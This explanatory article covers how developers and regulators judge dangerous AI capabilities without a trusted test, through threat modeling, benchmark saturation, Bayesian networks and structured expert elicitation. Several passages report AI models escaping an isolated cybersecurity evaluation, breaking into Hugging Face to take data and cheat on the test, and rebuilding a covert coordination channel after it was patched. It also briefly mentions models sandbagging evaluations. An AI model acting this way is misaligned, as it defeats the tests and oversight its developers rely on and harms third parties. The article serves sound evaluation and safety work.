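# Assessing a dangerous AI capability before any benchmark for it exists

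## What it means to judge a capability that no test covers

AI developers and the governments that regulate them test new models for abilities that could enable or cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Sometimes they have to assess a model without a test they can trust, because nobody has written one, running it would be dangerous or illegal, or the newest models all score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. They then rely on judgment, which they can make more rigorous with expert estimates, results on safer stand-in tasks and comparisons with earlier cases.

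### Basic terms

A model is a computer program, usually trained on data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as text, code or a command to another program. A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could enable or cause severe harm, and most impressive skills do not qualify. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts a skill as dangerous if it weakens an obstacle on a credible route to a harmful outcome. The guide compares the route to a ladder. A state laboratory starts high on the ladder because it has staff, money and materials, while a novice starts near the bottom. A model can add only some of the rungs. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges. The same model can therefore help one actor a great deal and another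 hardly at all.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, for example, measures multi-step mathematical reasoning with grade-school word problems, scored by counting the answers that exactly match the correct ones. A score has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed ways to measure traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. A model that uses a shortcut to find the right multiple-choice answers gets a high score without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

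A validated evaluation is a test whose scores have been shown to track the real-world ability it is meant to measure. Such tests are much scarcer than benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that only argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers academic work up to 2024, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests that developers build in-house.

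For misuse, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of test: automated question sets, red-teaming (specialists probing a model for harmful help) and human uplift trials. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with other available resources, such as an internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use the word for gains in ability that may create or amplify risk, while researchers on human performance use it for the effect of AI on people's work generally. Here it always has the safety sense.

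A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said extra safeguards are needed. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also provides for early-warning tests with an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Anthropic defines its thresholds by what a person could do. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. No score translates directly into either description, so a developer needs some judgment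 even with good tests, and much more without them.

### Three ways of lacking a test

In the simplest case, nobody has built the test. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could run telephone fraud without human help, picking the victims, calling them in a convincing voice, adjusting the story to their answers and collecting the money. The developer might find benchmarks for speech or planning but none that covers the whole operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a real gap of this kind in biology and chemistry. Evaluations in those fields generally assess one AI tool at a time, whereas a real weapons project might combine several from start to finish, and it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

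In other cases, assessors know what test they need but cannot run it. A direct test of whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon would have novices try to build one with its help. Running such a study or publishing its results could violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often substitute harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as synthesizing a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria.

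Tests of hacking ability carry a different hazard because they can do damage themselves. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment. They had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and taken information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that testers should not try to make them do so after such failures.

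A test can also exist and be safe to run but be saturated, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates them. Early comparisons of hacking ability between Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 relied on many benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, later, harder benchmarks showed a large gap in favor of Mythos Preview. Saturation was only part of the reason early comparisons missed this gap, because some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5.

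Saturation is a particular problem for tests meant to rule out a danger, because they can do so only when the model fails. A pass removes that reassurance, but a pass on a simplified task does not establish that the danger is real. Anthropic met this problem when it tested whether a model could carry out an online influence campaign by itself. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

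### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and found 29 of them highly saturated, including 14 in the highest category. The researchers drew most of the 60 from developers' own reports and widely cited papers, and did not single out tests of dangerous capabilities.

Their definition requires the leading models to be statistically indistinguishable and to score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the leading models have similar scores well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again. The definition leaves out human performance because models can surpass people and still differ measurably from one another.

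The researchers measure this by dividing the gap between the best score and the fifth-best by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio. The index equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls toward 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Values of 0.7 or more count as high.

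Suppose the best model scores 92 percent on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 88. To reduce the influence of test size, the study calculates the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, here 20. The standard error is then about 9.5 percentage points, and R, the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error, is about 0.42. This gives an index of about 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions in the formula, the standard error is about 2.1 points, R is 1.9 and the index is 0.03. When the researchers made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking barely moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, and most of the others moved to a neighboring one. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline count of 29 saturated benchmarks. Some of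 those 29 may only have stagnated, because the index treats the best observed score as the ceiling and can rate a benchmark as highly saturated even if the top models all score 30 percent.

A new test may not avoid the problem. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were already saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those older than five years. Benchmarks with secret questions did no better than public ones, although the sample included only four of them. Larger test sets did hold up better. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation is good news when a benchmark is valid, because the models have mastered the task, but mastery of a dangerous task is a bad outcome.

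Assessors can still learn about models' abilities from a saturated test by reading how the models solved it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment with historical data. The researchers took tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, kept only the transcripts in which newer models also succeeded, and tried to predict how those newer models would do on harder tasks. The best method used a language model to compare transcripts in pairs. It cut the prediction error by a factor of 5.3 relative to a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or used features such as length, did not reliably beat the baseline.

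In mathematics and science, though, the pairwise method did no better than the baseline in four of ten test periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering, when they arrived in early 2025. An assessor who relied on it then would have underestimated the risk just when a new kind of model made the question most pressing.

### Decisions that cannot wait, and two ways to get them wrong

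A developer with a new model must decide whether to train it further, whether to let staff use it, whether to release it, and what safeguards to add at each stage. Delaying these decisions still carries risk if training or internal use continues. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. The company patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, and they later used it in the intrusion without having been publicly released.

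New benchmarks take time and money to build, and a few jurisdictions have begun to make some risk management practices a legal duty, so developers often have to decide using the evidence they already have. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT-Agent as "High capability" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed a threshold. Policymakers face the same general problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

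An assessor can miss a real danger (a false negative) or restrict a harmless model (a false positive). Weak testing makes misses more likely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information and little time, and argue that wider access can reduce false negatives. Models can also cause misses by sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability during evaluations, as some have done in experiments.

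Restricting a harmless model is also a mistake, and it is easier to overlook, because a missed danger may end in an incident while a needless restriction only leaves work undone. For Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release configuration of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity and acknowledged that its filters would continue to block some benign requests. Such filters hinder some defenders, who also have uses for AI. After the July intrusion, for example, Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Still, a needless restriction is easier to undo than a mistaken release, because a developer can lift the restriction later but cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

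### Ability, tendency and harm

The invented fraud model's capability, its tendencies and the harm that results are easy to confuse. Its capability is whether it can talk a stranger into transferring money. Its tendencies, which researchers call "propensities", are whether it would do so when asked or refuse. The harm is how much people would lose, given banks' checks and the victims' own suspicion. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. For example, an obedient model with no bad tendencies of its own can be dangerous when a criminal uses it, and a model that does have bad tendencies may be too weak to hurt anyone.

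In biology, a model that helps people plan a dangerous procedure may not help them carry it out. In one study that CSIS describes, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure, though this result may not hold for later models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) states more generally that capability assessments focus on what models can do and do not directly measure the risk they pose.

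A model's tendencies matter to a capability assessment only when they distort the measurement, such as when the model refuses a task it could perform. To account for refusals, developers also test versions without safeguards, as Anthropic did in its influence-campaign test.

When no validated evaluation exists, assessors have three main methods. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from experts, and its value depends on how often such experts are right. Proxy tasks are safe or cheap tasks that assessors use to infer ability at a dangerous or expensive one, and the inference is only as good as the resemblance between the two. Analogy draws on earlier models, similar technologies and past trends, and can mislead when the new case differs in an important way. All three substitute for direct measurement, so assessors also need to decide when a test is good enough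 to take precedence over them, and what to do when that test saturates.

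## Breaking a feared capability into questions people can answer

Whether a model is dangerous is too broad a question for experts to reason about well. Threat modeling replaces it with smaller questions about who could use the model to cause which harm, and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes frameworks in which some developers begin with a catastrophic outcome and work out the causal pathways that could lead to it. Other assessors begin with attacks that have already happened. Both approaches produce a list of steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur, and assessors can then estimate how likely a model is to complete each one.

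### From a threat to a list of steps

An assessor first names the actor and the harm, because a state agency and an amateur need different kinds of help. The assessor then lists the steps between the actor's first move and the harm, finds the ones that stop most people today, and asks which of those a model could make easy. Each of these steps needs something observable, such as a test result, that would show whether the model has made it easy.

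In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew up seven typical attack chains, including phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords, money or access. To find the bottlenecks in each chain, they combined records of past breaches with experts' estimates of the resources an attacker needs at each stage. They then chose tests of whether AI could reduce those needs, for example by saving time or lowering the expertise required. They found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often left out scouting targets, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold in a network.

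The invented fraud model shows the procedure on a small scale. The actor is a criminal who starts the model and then does nothing else, and the harm is the money victims lose. All the probabilities in the table are also invented.

| Step | What stops people now | Possible indicator | Probability if earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Research on each person takes time | The model compiles accurate profiles of consenting volunteers | 0.9 |
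| Building a pretext | A believable story requires inside knowledge | Fraud investigators rate its scripts as convincing | 0.8 |
| Holding the live conversation | The caller must improvise, one victim at a time | Volunteers in simulated calls agree to pay | 0.5 |
| Moving the money | Banks question transfers and freeze accounts | The model completes transfers in a mock banking system | 0.3 |

The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108, or about 11 percent. The breakdown also shows that moving money is the biggest obstacle. If the model never failed at that step, its success rate would rise to 36 percent, compared with about 22 percent if it never failed at conversation.

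An assessor who forgot about moving the money would also get 36 percent, more than three times the correct figure. Leaving out a necessary step can only raise the estimate, because every probability is at most 1, while leaving out an alternative route lowers it. Suppose the model could also persuade victims to buy gift cards and read out the codes, and this works 20 percent of the time whether or not a bank transfer would. The chance that at least one method works is then 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, and the overall figure rises to about 16 percent.

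A subtler mistake is to treat conditional probabilities as independent. The 0.3 applies only to victims who have already agreed to pay. Of all the people who receive a convincing call, half agree and 30 percent of those pay, so the overall rate is 0.15. An assessor who puts 0.15 into the product in place of 0.3 gets 5.4 percent, half the correct result, because this counts the failed conversations twice. Assuming independence can also mislead an assessor about the next model. If a more persuasive model got 80 percent of victims to agree instead of half, the product would rise to about 17 percent, but only if the extra victims were as likely to pay as the others. They might be more cautious and back out when the bank calls.

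### Six steps and nine cyberattack models

The chance of success says nothing about how many people will try or how much each success costs. The basic formula for that is:

expected harm = frequency of attempts × probability of success × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-step method built around this formula. Its authors work at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management.

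1. Choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the steps of an attempt and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, which in practice means benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
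6. Combine the answers into a range for yearly harm.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from an amateur's phishing scheme, which redirects a company's invoice payments, to espionage by a leading state agency. The scenarios in between include ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, and sabotage of electricity networks. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics.

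The numbers in the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses depend heavily on judgment. To estimate how many groups carry out such attacks, the team began with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who use software supplied by larger gangs. It then narrowed the figure by group size, choice of target, extortion method and way of breaking in, which left about 10 groups. Its best guess was that each group makes 200 attempts a year. The success rates it considered most likely include 60 percent for getting into the network, 50 percent for running malicious code there, 65 percent for spreading to other machines and 30 percent for getting the victim to pay. Multiplying these by the rates for the remaining steps gives an overall success rate of about 1.9 percent, or roughly 38 paid ransoms from 2,000 attempts a year.

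That calculation looks more precise than it is. The team's plausible range was 1 to 40 groups and 75 to 500 attempts per group, so the yearly total could be anywhere from 75 to 20,000. The inputs also depend on one another. Two of the three calculations behind the figure of 200 attempts assumed that about 10 percent of attacks succeed technically, before any ransom is paid, but multiplying the most likely values for the technical steps gives about 6 percent. For the actual models, the team used Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying single best guesses. In this method, a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its plausible range and combines them to produce a range of possible totals.

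Outside experts reviewed these starting estimates. To test whether the review would catch errors, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one set of estimates.

Estimating the effect of AI was harder. The team used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. It asked cybersecurity experts questions like "If this is the hardest task a model can solve, how likely is an attacker with that model to complete this step?" Nine of the 43 experts it approached took part, and they estimated only the small-business ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model answer as five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario,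 which both groups estimated, the simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in late 2025 increased expected harm. The risk models showed a decrease for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that decrease was an artifact, because the simulated specialists gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values that had raised the average. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access. An assessor of the fraud model would face the same problem, since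 a score on hacking puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model can hold a persuasive telephone conversation. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The risk models are more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies and which tests are missing.

### A network for phishing

A simple chain works when each step follows from the one before, but in phishing several factors act at once, including the quality of the message, the attacker's skill and the strength of the company's email filter. A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram in which each node is an uncertain factor and each arrow shows that one factor affects the probability of another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the factors that point to it. When new evidence changes one node, a program recalculates the rest.

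Suppose a network has only two nodes, the quality of a phishing message and whether the recipient clicks on its link. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with only 12 percent for ordinary phishing messages. If 30 percent of messages are of expert quality (an invented figure), the overall click rate is (0.3 × 0.54) + (0.7 × 0.12), or about 25 percent. If a new model raises the share of expert-quality messages to 80 percent, the click rate rises to about 46 percent. The network can also be used to infer a message's quality from a click. At the original 30 percent share, the probability that a message someone clicked on was of expert quality is 0.162 ÷ 0.246,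 or about 66 percent.

Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, sketch a larger network for AI-assisted phishing. It links factors such as the AI's command of language and the company's email filtering to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They suggest evidence that could supply the probabilities for each part of the problem, such as tests of multistep planning and tool use for automated attacks, and records of past phishing for the volume of attacks. The network is an illustration without probabilities for its nodes, so it helps organize evidence but can't yet be used to estimate how dangerous a particular model is. They note that nobody has a standard way to turn evaluation results into such probabilities, and that some of the available data may be biased because security companies have a commercial reason to overstate threats.

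The SaferAI models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. Each step's chance of success depends on whether the previous step succeeded and on a benchmark score. This is enough to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not to answer every question about how the steps affect one another.

### Narrow questions or one broad question

How finely to divide a threat is disputed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that narrow and broad questions both have drawbacks. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a test, and they show which step holds attackers back. But a detailed list inevitably misses some routes that an expert would consider when answering a broader question. Experts may also imagine different versions of the attack when they estimate its parts, so that the combined figure does not describe any attack that could really happen.

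After the team published its models, a critic commented that asking cybersecurity experts directly about total damage would probably give a better estimate, especially if they knew more about the AI model than its benchmark scores. The critic argued that multiplying fixed numbers leaves out how people react. If an attack becomes profitable, more criminals will try it, and as losses grow, companies will spend more on defense. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the total. The critic also denied that narrow questions are better because experts agree on them more easily. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organizers combined the parts, and that disagreement doesn't show up in the model.

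The team replied that participants in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. It cited older research in which breaking up a question improved estimates, but accepted that those findings might not apply to AI risk and that combining the answers could cancel the gain. It also argued that a single figure for total damage would not show defenders where to act, and that experts answering a broad question might be picturing quite different scenarios.

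Errors in the individual estimates can compound. If each of the four fraud probabilities should be a fifth lower, the true chance of success is about 4.4 percent instead of 11. Random errors would partly cancel, but experts who share a mistaken belief about the model will tend to err in the same direction at every step.

Neither side had a direct comparison of the two approaches for AI risk. The critic's case is strongest for total harm, because the reactions of criminals and defenders mostly affect how many attempts occur and how much they cost. Those reactions matter less to whether a given model can complete a single attempt, which is the question in a capability assessment. An assessor can also ask experts both kinds of question. If their step-by-step answers imply an 11 percent chance of successful fraud but they put the overall chance at 2 percent, they probably have in mind an obstacle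 missing from the list. The assessor should identify that obstacle before combining their estimates.

### Threats that nobody has listed

All of these methods start from a scenario that someone has already thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favored historically common attacks. They defend this for a forecast of the next 12 months, arguing that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over so short a period. Even a new attack that someone has thought of is hard to fit into the method. If unskilled hackers have never attacked a uranium processing plant, the starting number of attempts is zero, and no multiplier can turn that into a useful estimate. Murray and colleagues say that assessors need a different approach for threats that nobody has imagined.

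One option is open-ended exploration, in which testers give a model a broad goal and watch how it pursues it. Jackson and colleagues recommend simulated environments and loosely defined problems over fixed knowledge questions because they bring out skills such as creativity and chaining actions together. Testers of the fraud model could give it a simulated town with banks, telephones and residents and tell it to obtain money, without prescribing the four steps. The model might find a route that makes one of the steps unnecessary. Finding no route is weaker evidence than finding one, since testers can explore only a small part of what the model might do.

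Incident reports can reveal methods that nobody thought to test. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk model would have predicted such events from the information available beforehand. But reports are published only after an attack, and they cover only what someone detected and chose to disclose. Murray and colleagues considered AI incident reports too scarce for their calculations.

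The categories on a list can also lead people to overlook a threat. All nine SaferAI scenarios have human attackers, so the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the attackers were AI models, would not have fit any of them.

Bayesian networks can partly address this with a leak term, the probability that the outcome occurs through a route the network leaves out. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, while accepting that they had not covered every route. If the fraud assessment included a leak term of 2 percent, the estimate would rise from 10.8 to about 12.6 percent. The 2 percent would be a guess, but readers could see and challenge it.

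## How to collect and combine expert estimates

Expert elicitation questions experts through a fixed procedure instead of an informal meeting. Each expert privately gives a numerical estimate, learns what the others think, and may then revise it. The organizers combine the estimates by a rule they chose in advance. This procedure can keep group discussion from distorting the experts' estimates, though it can't supply knowledge they lack.

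### Why an ordinary meeting gives poor estimates

Suppose the developer of the fraud model holds such a meeting. The head of security speaks first and says she would be surprised if more than 5 percent of attempts succeeded. Her figure becomes an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little. A junior fraud investigator privately thinks the figure is 40 percent, but he says 15 percent after two senior colleagues agree with the head of security. The minutes record that success is "unlikely but possible", which one reader takes to mean 1 percent and another takes to mean 30 percent.

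*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, lists overconfidence, anchoring, groupthink and ambiguous language among the common problems with expert estimates. It reports that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor predictors of who will estimate well, so deferring to senior people can do harm. The best predictor is a person's record on closely related questions, but organizers rarely have it. The guide therefore recommends recruiting a varied group of about 10 to 20 people, although accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12.

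Bad wording can spoil private answers too. If the developer asks how likely it is that the model can run telephone fraud, one expert may give the probability that it can do so at all, and another may give the share of attempts that would bring in money. A better question specifies the actor, the period and what to count: "A criminal starts the model and then does nothing else. Of 1,000 adults it tries to defraud in a month, how many will lose money?" Hemming and colleagues prefer counts like this because people misread them less often than percentages. They also suggest having at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, review the draft questions.

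In an invented example, three experts answer the fraud question. A bank security specialist says 50 out of 1,000 (5 percent), an AI researcher says 100 (10 percent) and a fraud investigator says 400 (40 percent).

### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts work separately. Each receives the same briefing and sends a facilitator an estimate with written reasons. The facilitator returns an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, including the reasons for any outliers, and the experts revise. The rounds continue until the estimates converge. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank, but the process is slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) says that three rounds typically take three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, ten experts working 20 hours each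 would cost $60,000 in fees.

Convergence can also be misleading. An expert who moves toward the middle may have learned something or may just be deferring to the group, and a written summary may not reveal that two people understood the question differently. The IDEA protocol adds a conversation to deal with such misunderstandings and doesn't require agreement. Its name stands for its four steps:

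1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how sure they are that the truth lies between the two limits.
2. **Discuss.** The organizers show everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, and the experts compare evidence and interpretations.
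3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging the low, best and high values separately.

Experts give their lower and upper limits before their best guess, so that they don't anchor on it. They also choose their own confidence level, normally between 50 and 100 percent, because research found that this reduces overconfidence. The organizers then stretch or shrink the intervals to a common level to make them comparable. If B is the best guess, L the lower limit, C the expert's confidence and S the common level, the new lower limit is B − (B − L) × S/C, and the upper limit works the same way. For example, if the AI researcher's best guess is 100 victims, with limits of 40 and 250 and 60 percent confidence, her interval at a common level of 80 percent runs from 20 to 300. For the probability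 of a single event, IDEA leaves out the confidence question, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability.

Hemming and colleagues describe a case where discussion improved estimates of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. This is a favorable example, but Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, also found that discussion removed ambiguity and improved estimates, and that pooled answers almost always beat individual ones.

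The SaferAI team used IDEA for its cyberattack models. Murray and colleagues took the median of the first-round answers instead of the average to limit the effect of outliers. They also gave experts the full risk model and background information before the first estimate, whereas Hemming and colleagues advise withholding background material until the discussion because people anchor on it. In the ransomware study, the experts' median first estimate of the average ransom, assuming access to the weakest AI model, was $550,000, exactly the starting figure on their worksheet. The experts may have anchored on that figure, or they may have thought that such a weak model would make no difference.

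The experts also had a heavy workload. The ransomware scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability, so Barrett, Murray and colleagues, who built the cyberattack models, needed 50 best guesses from each expert, with intervals and reasons. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Lorenz and Fritz later analyzed the worksheets and found that the experts had left 13 percent of the spaces for reasons blank.

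### Cooke's classical model

In their basic forms, Delphi and IDEA give every expert's estimate equal weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, tests the experts first and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that data can contradict.

Organizers can test experts with seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn but the experts do not. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that this lets organizers check judgments against data even when they have no data on the questions that matter. For each seed question, an expert usually gives three values, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges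 uncertainty well, about 5 percent of the true answers should fall in the lowest band, 45 percent in each of the two middle bands and 5 percent in the highest.

The calibration score measures how far the results depart from that pattern. If *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell in a band and *p* the expected share, the organizers calculate

2*M* × the sum over the four bands of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

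Analysts compare the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which shows how large a departure would arise by chance alone. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities are right would show a departure at least this large. Higher scores are better, and analysts often treat anything below 0.05 as poor.

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and the truths fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the bands. The formula gives 0.89 and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the truths fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the expert's "90 percent" intervals have missed six times out of ten, and the score drops to about 0.002. With 2, 3, 3 and 2, the intervals have missed four times but the score is still 0.10, so ten questions may be too few to identify even a seriously overconfident expert. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth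 Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. They also warn against giving much weight to differences between passing scores. In one of their examples, two experts gave identical intervals and differed only in four middle values. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower of the two middle bands.

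An expert could get a good calibration score by giving intervals too wide to be useful. The information score rewards more specific answers by comparing the expert's distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole range. For each of the four bands, the organizers divide the expert's probability by the band's share of the range, take the logarithm, and multiply the result by the expert's probability. They then add the four results. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores about 1.2, while one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Narrow intervals usually score higher, but a wide interval can also score well if the expert concentrates much of the probability in a small part of it. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 because they put 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

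An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and organizers can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually by much less, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by sounding precise. In the fraud example, the invented scores might be:

| Expert | Estimate | Calibration | Information | Weight |
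|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank security specialist | 5% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| AI researcher | 10% | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| Fraud investigator | 40% | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.1 |

Past studies give good reason to test experts. Hanea and Nane report that 73 percent of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. When experts were combined with equal weights, only 6.7 percent of the combined distributions across 74 studies scored below 0.05. In the 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weights gave clearly better calibration than equal weights in 51 percent, worse in 8 percent and about the same in the rest. The performance-weighted combinations were also more informative in the vast majority of studies. These comparisons are biased toward performance weighting because they use the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, but Hanea and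 Nane cite studies that used separate questions and reached the same conclusion.

### Seed questions for a new capability

The classical model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones, which is hard to check when the capability is new. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best are about future results in the same field that will be known soon after the elicitation. Past results in the same field or future results in a neighboring one are reasonable substitutes, and past results in a neighboring field are a last resort. In one study, experts were asked how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had not been known to infect. No data existed for that pair, so the organizers asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

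For the fraud model, the developer could ask how many volunteers will agree to pay in a trial of an older model that ends next month. It could also ask what share of reported telephone frauds by human callers led to a loss, if an official report with the answer is about to appear. The first question tests knowledge of AI and the second tests knowledge of fraud, so different experts are likely to do well on each. Asking mostly about fraud would give more weight to the bank specialist, who may know little about what the new model can do, while asking mostly about AI would give more weight to the researcher, even on how banks freeze accounts. Hanea and Nane suggest balancing the subjects or using separate panels, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well experts' knowledge carries over to neighboring fields.

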